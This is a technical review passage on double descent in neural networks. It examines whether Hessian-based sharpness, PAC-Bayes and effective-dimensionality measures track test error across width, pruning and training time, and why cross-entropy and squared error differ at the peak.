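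The stopping rule looks more important, at least for the Hessian measures. Cross-entropy keeps falling after a network has classified every training image correctly, and the curvature falls with it, as the next section explains. After 4,000 epochs, the wide networks in the noisy sweep have almost no training loss, while those near the threshold still haven't fully fitted the wrong labels. Part of the drop in curvature beyond the peak may therefore reflect how completely each network has fitted its data. The clean networks stopped under a different rule. If that rule ended all runs at about the same training loss, it would have removed this source of variation in the eigenvalue and the trace. Coefficients of 0.07 and 0.16 are consistent with this explanation. Training clean networks for 4,000 epochs, or stopping the noisy ones at a common loss, would test it.

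The noise is the best candidate explanation for why the low-pass filter measure points the wrong way, since none of the above would cause that. A ResNet18 of width 64 has about 11 million weights and one of width 32 about 2.8 million, so noise with a fixed standard deviation moves the wider network twice as far. Bisla's group rescale every filter to length 1 before measuring, which makes the effect easy to calculate. A filter in the last block of a network of width k has 9 × 8k weights, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a typical length of 0.48 at width 32 and 0.68 at width 64. Neither is small relative to the filter's length of 1, and the noise is 40% larger in the wider network.

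For small noise, the extra distance would not matter, because the loss would rise by half the noise variance times the trace, regardless of the number of weights. The trace doesn't rise with width in these networks, because it has a weak positive correlation with the gap, and the gap shrinks as networks widen. If the low-pass filter measure still rises with width, the noise must be reaching parts of the loss surface that the curvature at the solution predicts poorly. Higher training loss probably doesn't explain the rise, since wider networks generally fit their training data at least as well as narrower ones.

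The CIFAR-100 results support the same conclusion. The plain PAC-Bayes measure also adds equal noise to every weight. On clean labels, it rose with width, and its correlation with test loss was −0.84. Scaling the noise to the size of each weight changed the correlation to 0.71. Maddox and colleagues report that this correction reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Adding 20% label noise also turned the plain measure's correlation positive, from −0.84 to 0.66. This resembles the Bisla result, where a fixed-noise measure worked with noisy labels and failed with clean ones. At the threshold, where networks of widths 8 to 12 could only just fit the data, the PAC-Bayes measure was 1,000 to 10,000 times higher, so these networks tolerated 30 to 100 times less noise in their weights. This spike probably made the correlation positive by outweighing the slow rise at greater widths.

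A spike in a measure can also distort its correlation with test loss. When one network's value is far larger than all the others, Pearson's coefficient depends almost entirely on that network's error, whichever measure is used. With label noise, the plain PAC-Bayes measure, the magnitude-aware version and the path norm have nearly identical correlations with test loss (0.66, 0.69 and 0.67), probably because the same few narrow networks determine all three.

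### Correcting for width

Whether wider networks count as flatter can depend on their parameterisation, the rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates as layers get wider. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), a paper on networks that learn one task after another, reports that the largest eigenvalue, adjusted for the learning rate, stays about the same at every width under the maximal update parameterisation. It also reports that sharpness falls in inverse proportion to width under the neural tangent parameterisation, as long as training is short. The right way to correct a sharpness measure for width therefore depends on the parameterisation.

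The same paper suggests dividing the trace by the number of parameters. This would reverse many of the awkward results, but for a bad reason. Going from width 32 to 64 roughly quadruples the number of weights in a ResNet18, so a trace that stayed constant, or even doubled, would fall after the division. Where test error also falls with width, the corrected trace would correlate well with it even if curvature had nothing to do with the error. The correction would need support from a width sweep that includes the peak in test error.

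The learning rate also affects sharpness. Gradient descent tends to settle where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is inversely proportional to the learning rate, a regime called the edge of stability. In networks trained this way, the learning rate largely determines the largest eigenvalue, so width has little influence on it. This may be another reason for the 0.07.

No work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat either width sweep. The closest, Cheng et al. (2026), varied training settings and optimisers instead. Measures that use large weight perturbations did better in their tests, which seems to contradict the failure of the low-pass filter measure across widths. But they scaled each perturbation to the size of the weight, whereas Bisla et al. added the same noise everywhere. It would be useful to test scaled perturbations over a range of widths that includes the peak.

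Cheng's group also found that complexity is better measured on a network's outputs than on its weights. They take the class scores on a fixed set of examples, subtract each example's average score, and compute the overall size of what remains. Two networks that compute the same function get the same value even if their weights differ, so such a measure would avoid the problem of comparing networks with different numbers of parameters. They did not use this measure on a double-descent curve.

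### The two papers on effective dimensionality

Label noise can't explain why effective dimensionality tracked test error for one group and not the other. Maddox's group also trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels corrupted, and effective dimensionality still had a correlation of 0.88 with test error.

The choice of networks probably matters more. Maddox's correlations leave out every network with a training loss above 0.1, and Maddox's explanation of the narrow networks implies that including them would make the match worse. If Bisla's sweep began at the smallest widths, it included networks too small to fit the data, and these count against the measure. Effective dimensionality could therefore do well in Maddox's test and badly in Bisla's even if it behaved the same way in both.

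Effective dimensionality is the sum of λ/(λ + z) over the eigenvalues λ, where z is a constant. When all the eigenvalues are far below z, each term is close to λ/z, so the sum is close to the trace divided by z and ranks networks as the trace does. In Bisla's sweep, the trace followed the error but effective dimensionality did not. If both used the same eigenvalues, many of the eigenvalues that mattered were probably comparable to z or larger.

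In that range the measure responds weakly to changes in steepness, as it did in the artificial bowls that Bisla's group tested. The trace will track the error much better if all the eigenvalues rise and fall together along a width sweep, but effective dimensionality may do better if the number of steep directions changes. The two groups trained with different optimisers, for very different lengths of time, on datasets with 10 and 100 classes, and any of these differences could change the eigenvalues in either of these ways.

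The number of classes could matter. Several studies reviewed by Yang's group, discussed below, link the few eigenvalues that stand far above the rest in a trained classifier to its classes. The 100 largest eigenvalues may therefore cover most of these outliers and little else on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 they would extend well into the bulk of small ones. Neither of the two papers reports a width sweep that isolates this factor, so its effect is only a possibility.

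### Flat solutions with barriers between them

The curvature at a solution describes only its immediate surroundings, not how it relates to other solutions. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 over a grid of widths and batch sizes, with five runs per combination. They measured the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian, and also compared separately trained networks in two ways.

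The first comparison, mode connectivity, measures whether a path of low loss joins two solutions. A search adjusts a curve between the two sets of weights to keep the loss along it as low as possible. The score is the average loss of the two end points minus the loss at the point on the curve that differs most from that average. In practice, Yang's group mostly used training error in place of loss. If both networks have zero training error but the error along the best curve peaks at 12%, the score is −12, which indicates a barrier. A score near zero means the solutions are connected. The second comparison measures how similarly two networks respond to blends of training images. Both comparisons use only training data, but they require several trained networks, and mode connectivity also requires further training to find the curves.

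On clean labels, their grid splits into four regions.

| Width | Batch size | Training loss | Curvature | Low-loss path between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Small | High | High | No |
| Wide | Small | High | High | Networks have not reached a good minimum |
| Narrow | Large | Low | Low | No |
| Wide | Large | Low | Low | Yes |

The bottom two rows matter most for double descent. Both kinds of network have fitted the data and have almost the same Hessian eigenvalues, but the wide ones have higher test accuracy. This agrees with the near-zero correlations for the largest eigenvalue and the trace in Bisla's clean networks. Accuracy was best where the loss surface was flat and connected and the trained networks gave similar outputs, so flatness still matters but isn't enough by itself.

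With 10% of the labels randomised, test accuracy showed double descent over both width and batch size. The band of poor accuracy runs along the boundary where training loss and curvature drop. Bisla's group reported that curvature followed the error curve in their sweep, but here test error peaks where curvature steps from high to low. Curvature can therefore show where the peak is, but it would rank the networks on the high-curvature side as the worst, although those in the band do worse.

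Yang's group found a direct example in which curvature is misleading. At certain narrow widths, small batches gave the best test accuracy but left the network in a sharp region with a training loss well above zero. Larger batches took it to a flat region with almost no training loss, but its test accuracy was lower. Choosing the flatter network by its largest Hessian eigenvalue or trace would therefore mean choosing the less accurate one. They attribute this to combining a constant learning rate with large batches, which gives the optimiser too little random movement to find better solutions. They saw the effect only when the learning rate did not decay.

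The Hessian trace also hardly changed when Yang's group varied the share of wrong labels, as long as the training loss was small. This resembles linear regression, where the Hessian doesn't depend on the labels and so can't be used to predict how high the peak in test error will be. Connectivity and the similarity between networks, however, both got worse as the share of wrong labels increased.

Over a tenfold range of training-set sizes, larger sets also gave better accuracy but higher curvature and worse connectivity. Only the similarity between networks improved along with accuracy. This fits Umar and colleagues' later finding that disagreement between networks rises and falls with test error. Comparing several trained networks may be more informative about double descent than examining the loss surface around one, but it requires training them all.

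### Pruning a network instead of widening it

Pruning shrinks a trained network by removing weights, the reverse of a width sweep. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that test accuracy follows a similar curve as they pruned a network. They trained it, removed the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the rest to near their starting values, retrained, and repeated. After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain. With noisy labels, test accuracy fell as they removed weights, then improved, and finally collapsed when too few were left. The low point before the improvement came near the interpolation threshold, where training accuracy was about to drop. The pattern held for a small network on handwritten digits and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even when they removed weights at random, but they did not see it without label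 noise.

They argue that flatness can't explain this curve and that learning distance does better. Learning distance is the straight-line distance between the original starting weights and the final ones, counting pruned weights as zero. The evidence against flatness is weaker than it may seem, because they did not compute a sharpness measure for the pruned networks along the curve. They considered it unfair to compare sharpness across these networks, since pruning changes the number of dimensions in which the weights can move.

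The evidence here is indirect and comes from pruned ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with 40% label noise. Researchers restored the missing weights at zero and continued training with a small learning rate. If a pruned solution lay in a wide, flat basin of the full network's loss surface, the weights should have stayed close to it. In the heavily pruned networks, the weights moved away and the networks overfit badly. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from the pruned solution to the new one, so no barrier kept the weights near the pruned solution. The new solutions also looked sharper than those of networks that had never been pruned, and heavier pruning led to sharper solutions.

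This does show that the good, heavily pruned networks are not at minima of the full loss surface, flat or otherwise, because restoring the weights adds directions in which the loss decreases. But the experiment doesn't measure flatness within the weights that survive pruning, which corresponds to the curvature of a narrow network in a width sweep, where the missing filters don't exist. The sharpness plots describe the networks after retraining, when they had already overfitted. He et al. therefore rule out one version of the flatness explanation and leave open whether the Hessian of the pruned network follows its test error.

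How closely learning distance tracks test accuracy depends on the dataset. On handwritten digits with 20% label noise, the distance peaked where test accuracy was lowest, then fell as accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, it fell during the recovery but had no clear peak. The networks near the threshold were no further from their starting point than the unpruned network, yet they had lower test accuracy. He's group suspects the cause is rescaling between layers, which changes the distance but not the function. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signal inside the network, makes such changes even easier.

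Pruning also sets a minimum for the distance, because each pruned weight adds the square of its starting value to the squared distance. A network with every weight removed has a distance equal to the length of its original weight vector, however little it has learned. At extreme sparsity, the distance therefore mostly reflects the deleted weights. He et al. note that it becomes less informative in this range, where test accuracy falls for the last time.

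## Why squared error and cross-entropy give different curvature at the peak

In Bisla's noisy width sweep, sharpness peaked along with test error. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues found the reverse in small networks trained with cross-entropy (*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*), where the loss surface was almost perfectly flat around the networks with the highest test loss. With squared error, similar networks behave like linear regression, and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue goes to zero at the peak.

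Huang and Deng report that the peak has been explained rigorously for linear regression, random features and kernel methods, but that there is no complete theory for neural networks yet. Singh's group derive a partial theory, and their derivation shows where the loss function matters.

### Adding one example to the training set

Suppose a network has finished training on n examples, and training resumes with one new example added. The weights shift a little to fit the new example, and its loss drops. The network had not seen the example before the shift, so its loss then was on average the test loss. Since the example is now training data, the test loss equals the loss on a training example plus the drop.

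The curvature determines how large the drop is. The slope of the old training loss is zero at the old minimum. The new example adds a slope of g/(n + 1), where g is the gradient of its own loss. The weights then move until the old loss pushes back equally hard, which happens after a step of about −H⁻¹g/(n + 1), where H is the Hessian. Multiplying this step by g gives the change in the new example's loss, so on average

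test loss ≈ loss on the added example + (average of gᵀH⁻¹g) / (n + 1)

In the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, a gradient of (1, 1) gives gᵀH⁻¹g = 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. Almost all of it comes from the shallow direction, because the weights move furthest there.

For a network with one output, Singh and colleagues then replace the average with something smaller and simpler:

test loss ≥ loss on the added example + σ²αμ / ((n + 1)λ)

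Here λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the training Hessian, and σ² is the smallest non-zero squared slope of the loss with respect to the network's output among unseen examples. For squared error, σ² is the smallest non-zero squared prediction error among those examples. α is the share of unseen examples with a non-zero slope, and μ measures how strongly the output responds to the weights in the direction where it responds least. As λ goes to zero, the right-hand side grows without limit.

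The full average involves a sum of 1/λ over all non-zero eigenvalues λ, and the bound keeps only the largest term. Dropping the other terms changes little near the peak. In the squared-error experiments, the largest term made up 86% of the sum on CIFAR-10 and 98% on handwritten digits.

### How far the derivation can be trusted

We can check the formula with linear regression, where the effect of adding an example has an exact solution. If the prediction error on the new example is r, refitting shrinks it to r/(1 + h), where h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. The loss on that example is ½r², so it can drop by at most that much, but the formula gives a drop of r²h. With 100 training examples and 50 Gaussian features, h averages 1.02, so the estimated drop is about twice the test loss. With 90 features, it is roughly 20 times the test loss.

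Singh's group argue that the terms they leave out are negligible when n² is much larger than the number of weights p. Here n² is 10,000 and p is 50, yet the formula fails. The next term in the expansion, ½r²h², is about half the size of the first at 50 features and larger than it at 90. Their own calculation for the opposite procedure, leaving one example out, also suggests that the second-order term matters, since the exact least-squares answer is reproduced only when that term is included.

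So the inequality can't hold near the peak, but it does depend on the right quantity, since the exact noise error in linear regression is also proportional to the sum of 1/λ.

The proof also doesn't show that the test loss falls again beyond the threshold. The Hessian has no ordinary inverse there, so the proof adds a small constant to every eigenvalue and then lets it shrink to zero. As the constant shrinks, the contribution of the zero eigenvalues grows without limit. The proof discards that contribution, which is legitimate in a lower bound, so it shows only that the bound falls again for larger networks.

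### What the assumptions cost

The bound assumes only that the network does not predict every unseen example perfectly. This assumption is easy to satisfy, but the smallest slope σ² can be tiny, which makes the bound weak. When computing the bound, Singh's group therefore counts only unseen examples whose slope exceeds a chosen tolerance.

Showing that λ vanishes at the threshold takes three more assumptions, all for squared error. The Hessian of a neural network has two parts. The first is the average of the outer products of the output gradients, which plays the role of X′X/n in linear regression. The second multiplies each training error by the second derivative of the network's output. One assumption is that the second part is zero, which is true if every training error is zero. In the paper's one-hidden-layer networks, the spectra with and without this part matched after 20,000 epochs.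 But we can learn little from the theory about networks too small to fit their data, especially with noisy labels, because their training errors stay large.

They also assume that training changes the smallest eigenvalue of the gradient matrix by no more than a constant factor. On small networks, the final value was between 0.34 and 12 times the initial one, with a median of 2. The bound depends on the ratio of these extremes, so this assumption alone weakens it by a factor of about 40.

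Finally, they assume that at the start of training, the output gradients on different examples are independent random vectors without heavy tails. Random matrix theory then gives λ in proportion to (1 − c√(p/n))², where c depends on the distribution of the gradients. This is zero at p = n/c². (The theorem itself prints n/√c, but the two agree when c = 1, where both put the peak at p = n.)

All the assumptions hold in their worked example of a random features model, which is in effect linear regression on fixed features. For networks in which every layer is trained, the evidence for them comes from the measurements.

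### Why the squared-error peak sits near Kn

With squared error, as in Belkin's digit experiment, a network must match K numbers per example, one for each output. Each example therefore adds at most K independent directions to the Hessian, so with p weights and n examples the Hessian's rank is at most the smaller of p and Kn. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue comes close to zero at about p = Kn, where the limit on the rank switches from p to Kn as the network grows.

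Label noise affects the bound through σ². Noisier labels lead to larger prediction errors, which the bound multiplies by 1/λ, much as in linear regression. Singh's group describes σ² as growing in proportion to the noise. This proportional growth is clearer for the average squared error than for the smallest one, which may not change much when a few more labels are wrong.

The experiments used MNIST-1D, which Greydanus designed as a small but difficult substitute for images of handwritten digits (*Scaling down Deep Learning*, 2020). Each example is a sequence of 40 numbers, made by shifting, stretching and blurring one of ten digit-like templates. Singh's group needed a small dataset because they computed every eigenvalue of the exact Hessian in 64-bit arithmetic, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of weights.

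The experiments used networks with two and three layers of weights, trained by stochastic gradient descent for 5,000 epochs with five random seeds for each size. The two-layer networks had 1 to 151 hidden units. At both depths, test loss peaked at about p = Kn, and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue fell towards zero there. The pattern held when the two hidden layers of the deeper network had very different widths. It also appeared on shrunken versions of CIFAR-10 and a standard digits dataset, but those tests used only 40 training images, which puts the peak at about 400 weights, or 7 hidden units.

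This confirms the link between the peak and the flattest constrained direction in networks that learn their own features, but it doesn't mean that the whole surface goes flat. *Flatland* (2026) notes that when squared error is averaged over the K outputs, the largest eigenvalue can't fall below 2/K, or 0.2 for ten classes. This is because changing an output's bias (a constant added to it) changes the output by the same amount, and squared error has the same curvature everywhere. For cross-entropy, the corresponding lower bound is zero.

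### With cross-entropy, the whole spectrum collapses

Greydanus noticed that with a log-likelihood loss, which for classification is the same as cross-entropy, the peak comes at about n weights, regardless of the number of outputs. By the rank argument, the peak should instead come at (K − 1)n weights for K classes, which is 9n for ten classes. Adding the same constant to every class score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so each example constrains only K − 1 directions.

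Singh and colleagues trained two-layer networks of different sizes with cross-entropy for 40,000 epochs. Test loss peaked very high near p = n, while test error peaked only slightly. Near the same size, every eigenvalue of the Hessian collapsed towards zero. The solutions with the worst test loss were therefore the flattest of the sweep by any measure based on those eigenvalues, including the largest eigenvalue and the trace. They saw this collapse only around p = n, not in much larger networks.

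The training loss followed the same pattern as the eigenvalues. Larger networks still had a loss above 0.00001 after 80,000 epochs, while networks near the peak reached zero, to machine precision, in half that many.

From this they propose the "vanishing Hessian hypothesis" that, near p = n, stochastic gradient descent finds points where the Hessian is zero, and that extra weights help a network avoid such points or approach them much more slowly. This is a conjecture based on one family of small networks, and they leave testing it to later work. They also do not derive why the collapse comes at n instead of 9n. One possible reason is that cross-entropy requires only that the correct class score highest, which is easier than matching ten target values, but this is a guess.

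### How confidence removes curvature

Take a classifier with two classes and let q be the probability it gives to an example's training label. As the score for that label rises, the loss falls with slope −(1 − q), and the second derivative is q(1 − q):

| Probability of the label, q | q(1 − q) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

With two classes, the second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the model's score is q(1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives the correct class. An example's contribution to the Hessian is this factor times the outer product of the score's gradient with itself, plus a term proportional to 1 − q. Both terms shrink to zero as q approaches 1. With more classes, the factor becomes a matrix, and *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) shows that its size is at most 2(1 − q). Squared error has no factor that shrinks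 as the fit improves. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), the trace of the Hessian near a perfect fit depends only on the size of the output gradients.

The gradients usually grow during training, which works against the collapse in curvature. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) attributes the late drop in sharpness under cross-entropy to the second derivative of the loss falling faster than the gradients grow. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) explains that this second derivative shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, while the gradients grow only as a power of the weights, so a network can become flatter just by becoming more confident.

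Confidence also raises the test loss. Suppose a two-class network gets 10% of unseen examples wrong and always scores its chosen class 5 above the other. Its average test loss is about 0.51, and q(1 − q) on the training examples, which it gets right, is 0.0066. If every gap rises to 20, the test loss becomes 2.0 and q(1 − q) falls to 0.000000002, but the test error is still 10%. This probably explains much of why Singh's group found a huge peak in test loss alongside vanishing curvature and only a slight peak in test error. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a similar effect late in training, when extreme scores raised the test loss after test accuracy had levelled off.

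Rounding may explain why the training loss reached exactly zero. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report that the loss on an example becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic once the correct class's score exceeds the others by about 16. By then 1 − q is already about one ten-millionth, so the curvature does collapse, even if the true loss is not exactly zero. In their experiments, label smoothing, which keeps the target probability below 1, stopped the scores from growing without limit and kept the largest eigenvalue from vanishing.

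### Two experiments that point in opposite directions

Both experiments used networks trained on class labels, and both found a peak over width. They differ in almost everything else.

| | Singh and colleagues | Bisla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | MNIST-1D, no label noise reported | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong labels |
| Network | One hidden layer | ResNet18, up to about 11 million weights |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
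| Length of training | 40,000 epochs | 4,000 epochs |
| Peak measured in | Mainly test loss | Validation error |
| Largest eigenvalue near the peak | Close to zero | High |

The following explanation is an inference that neither group tested. An example's curvature is roughly the factor above times the squared gradient of its score. The explanation depends on how confident the networks at the peak are about their training labels.

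Label noise is the strongest candidate for explaining the difference. A narrow network that has learned only the true labels gives them a probability of about 0.8, so the factor p(1 − p), summed over the ten classes, is 0.36 on every example. In a wide network that gives every training label a probability of 0.9999, the sum is at most 0.0002. Networks near the threshold fall between these two cases. Their outputs have to change sharply around isolated wrong labels to fit them, which probably makes their gradients large. Large gradients combined with a factor that is not yet close to zero would produce a peak in curvature.

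A few poorly fitted examples are enough to keep the curvature up. If 99 of 100 examples have q = 0.9999 and one has q = 0.9, that one contributes 90% of the total factor. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) ties curvature to the training examples with the smallest margins, and reports that curvature falls once all the margins are positive and growing. With 10,000 wrong labels in CIFAR-10, a network at the threshold is likely to have many such examples. In Singh's clean data, the networks near the peak had no such examples left and were the most confident of the sweep.

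Training length matters because the collapse takes time, but epoch counts can't be compared directly. An epoch may be only a few steps on a very small dataset, compared with hundreds on CIFAR-10. Longer training would probably flatten the ResNets at the threshold too, once they fitted the wrong labels confidently. The peak in sharpness might then shrink or turn into a dip.

The optimiser alone is a poor explanation. Adam keeps moving quickly when gradients become tiny, while ordinary stochastic gradient descent slows down, so Adam should make curvature collapse sooner. Yet curvature stayed high at the peak in the experiment that used Adam. Network size could also matter, but neither experiment isolates its effect. Singh's larger networks took longer to reach zero loss than those at the threshold, which is odd because wider networks usually fit their data faster. If this slower fitting is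 peculiar to tiny networks, the dip in curvature may be as well.

Plotting test error instead of test loss can't change the curvature, so it doesn't explain the reversal. It does make the reversal less surprising, because Singh's flattest networks have only slightly higher test error than their neighbours.

Earlier results on clean labels suggest that how far a network has fitted its data matters more than its width. Bisla's clean networks all stopped training at a cross-entropy of about 0.01, which may be why their largest eigenvalue was so weakly related to the generalisation gap. Yang's fitted ResNets had similar eigenvalues at every width. But neither comparison covers the peak under conditions like Singh's.

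An experiment on MNIST-1D would take little compute and could settle whether confidence is the explanation. It would train the same range of widths with 0% and 20% wrong labels, save each network at many points up to 40,000 epochs, and record the largest eigenvalue, the average factor and the average squared gradient separately. It would then compare widths both at equal epochs and at equal training loss. If confidence is the explanation, the networks trained with wrong labels should show a peak in curvature at first and a dip once they predict those labels with high confidence, and most of the change should come from the factor. If they still have a peak after their training loss has fallen as low as that of Singh's networks, which were trained on clean labels, the explanation is wrong, and the next step would be to vary network size.

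## Error and sharpness over the course of training

A network's number of parameters and loss surface stay the same during training, so a change in size can't explain why its test error falls, rises and falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues treat longer training as another way to raise effective model complexity, since it lets a network fit more examples. Three papers from 2020 and 2021 argue instead that a model learns some parts of the signal quickly and others slowly, and that error rises in between.

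### A fast feature and a slow one

The simplest case is a linear model with two features, trained by gradient descent from zero weights on far more examples than features. The variance c of a feature is also the curvature of the training loss along that feature's weight. Each step closes a share ηc of the gap between the weight and its best-fitting value, where η is the step size. After t steps, a share m = (1 − ηc)^t of the gap remains, and the feature adds about

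B·m² + v·(1 − m)²

to the error on new examples. B is the error from ignoring the feature altogether, and v is the variance of the label noise divided by the number of examples. The B term shrinks as the model learns. The v term grows, because the noise has shifted the value that the weight is moving towards. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, derived this formula and proved that it is close to the true error, with high probability, when examples greatly outnumber features.

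In their example, the fast feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a true weight of 1.5, and the slow feature has a standard deviation of 0.15 and a true weight of 10. Both have B = 2.25, so they matter equally for prediction. With a step size of 0.05, half of the gap closes in about 14 steps for the fast feature and 616 for the slow one. The table gives the error computed from the formula at two noise levels.

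| Steps | Fast feature, v = 2 | Slow feature, v = 2 | Total, v = 2 | Total, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 15 | 1.06 | 2.18 | 3.23 | 2.80 |
| 75 | 1.92 | 1.91 | 3.83 | 2.38 |
| 300 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 3.31 | 1.69 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 | 1.14 |
| 5,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 3.99 | 1.00 |

With v = 2, each feature on its own gives an ordinary U-shaped error curve, and the two curves reach their minimums 655 steps apart. The total error peaks near step 75, when the model has overfitted the fast feature and barely started learning the slow one. With v = 0.5, there is no peak. By the formula, overfitting the fast feature raises the error more than learning the slow feature lowers it only when v exceeds about 0.73.

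Heckel and Yilmaz remove the peak by giving each feature its own step size. When they raise the slow feature's step size from 0.05 to 2.2, the errors from both features reach their minimum at step 15, where the total error is 2.12. With the original step size, the total error at the best stopping point is 3.06.

The example is awkward in two ways. With 100 examples, v = 2 means a noise variance of 200, while the signal's variance is only 4.5, so the bump would be hard to see in the error on noisy labels. Models with many features need less noise, because each feature adds its own v term. The error also rises a second time, to 4, as the model overfits the slow feature too.

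Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, avoid this second rise by putting noise only on the directions the model learns quickly. In the two-feature example, this would let the slow feature's error go to zero, and the total would settle at 2.0, its lowest value. Their own model has many features of equal variance, and the spread in learning speeds comes from the random sample. Its error falls a second time only when the number of features is close to the number of examples and the noise exceeds a threshold. With too much noise, the error still falls a second time but ends above its first low point.

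Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, solved a linear model with one large group of fast features and one of slow features. They write the test error as

½(1 + Q − 2R)

where R measures how well the model's weights line up with the true ones and Q measures how large the weights are. The error rises whenever Q grows by more than twice as much as R, which happens while the model overfits the fast features. Later the slow features raise R, and the error falls again. If the slow features are 100,000 times smaller than the fast ones, the model practically never learns them and the error stays high.

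The formulas in their main text contain no label noise. Instead, the slow features act as noise until the model learns them, just as missing features do in ordinary regression. This suggests that the effect requires something in the labels that the model can't yet predict, and that wrong labels are only one source of this.

*Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) extends the analysis to two-layer linear networks. It finds that the correlation between inputs and outputs also matters in these networks, and that the second fall in error can arise in a way that is not possible with a single layer.

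### Testing the explanation on deep networks

We don't know how fast a deep network learns each feature, so the evidence comes from changing the training and seeing whether the peak in test error goes away. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. At the start of training, the weight changes that most affected the network's outputs were mostly in the final layer, so that layer would learn fastest. Using a smaller step size for the final layer removed the peak and improved the best test error. In ResNet18, a smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed the peak.

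They also measured the variance of the convolutional network's predictions and found that it rose throughout training. As width increases, by contrast, the variance rises and then falls, and its fall produces the second fall in error. Double descent over training and over width therefore seem to have different causes, at least in this network. Their theory for nonlinear networks is much weaker evidence, since it gives only an upper bound on the error and requires networks far wider than those used in practice.

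Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet18s of several widths on CIFAR-10, with 0 to 10% label noise and ten random seeds for each setting. Without noise, test error fell steadily at every width. At 2.5% noise, a small peak appeared in networks of standard width or wider, and it grew with more noise. For the standard-width network, error was lowest at the end of training with 2.5 to 5% noise, but with 10% noise it was lowest at the first low point, before the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues, using different training settings, had found a case at 10% noise where error was lower at the end of training, so the noise level above which the first low point is better probably depends on those settings.

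In a further experiment, fine detail was removed from the training images by keeping only the 100 directions in which the pixels vary most, which account for 90% of the variance. The peak in test error disappeared, as it should if it depends on useful features that the network learns late. Test error also got worse overall, which suggests that the discarded features were useful. But removing them changes the task in other ways too, and the test images kept their detail, so the result supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

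In a more telling experiment, they stopped training at various epochs and replaced the final layer's weights with a formula for where those weights would end up after unlimited training on the current features. The peak vanished at every noise level they tried, from 0 to 40%, and the error was as low as or lower than with standard training. The formula is an approximation that turns cross-entropy into something close to least squares, so part of the benefit may come from changing the loss.

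Stephenson and Lee call this a counterexample to effective model complexity, because test error doesn't peak as the procedure passes the point where it can fit all the data. That seems too strong. Under the hypothesis, increasing complexity near that point can help or hurt, so a smooth curve doesn't contradict it. The experiment does show that fitting every label is not enough to produce a peak.

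### Two experiments from 2026

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, tracked the clean and wrongly labelled training images separately. They trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise, using Adam with a very small step size. They trained the largest network for 100,000 epochs and the others for a million.

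The largest network learned the clean labels during the first 100 epochs without fitting the wrong ones. From about epoch 100 to epoch 7,000 it fitted the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. The test loss then fell even though the network still fitted the wrong labels, which researchers call benign overfitting. The two smaller networks also learned the clean labels first and ended up fitting both kinds about as well as the largest one did, but their test loss never fell a second time.

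The smallest network has about 3.7 million weights, the middle one 9.2 million and the largest 14.4 million. All three have many more weights than the 500,000 numbers they must match to fit ten outputs for each of 50,000 images. Neither the number of weights nor an exact fit therefore determines whether the second descent occurs.

For each class, Kubo and colleagues compared the average activity that correctly labelled and wrongly labelled images produced in each layer. As the networks fitted the wrong labels, these averages moved apart, especially in the later layers. They suggest that the network sends the two kinds of image along different paths, so that memorising the wrongly labelled images does little harm to how it handles the others. But the middle network separated them about as well as the largest, and its test error didn't fall a second time, so separation can't be sufficient for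 a second fall.

They also found that one unit in the second layer of the largest network became far more active than the rest, starting at about the epoch when the test loss began to fall. They propose that this unit compresses the general pattern of the images and lets the rest of the network memorise. Similar units appeared in the smaller networks, but only near the end of a million epochs. The timing suggests a link between the unit's activity and the fall in test loss, but we can't tell which caused the other from three networks that differ in both depth and width.

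*Two Speeds of Learning* (May 2026) divides a network into its final layer and the earlier layers, which produce the features the final layer uses. It follows a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam for 4,000 epochs. At each checkpoint, it trains a new final layer on the frozen features to measure their quality independently of the network's own final layer. It also measures the critical dimension, the number of random directions in feature space needed to keep the classes separable. A lower critical dimension means better-organised features.

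With noisy labels, the fresh final layer did better than the network's own. While the network's test accuracy fell, the fresh layer's accuracy levelled off and the critical dimension rose, so the features themselves were deteriorating. During the recovery, the features became more closely aligned with the wrong labels than with the right ones, and the wrong labels dominated the final layer's updates. These effects disappeared without label noise. The paper concludes that epoch-wise double descent results from an unusual training recipe and tells us little about how networks normally learn.

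### Where the explanations disagree

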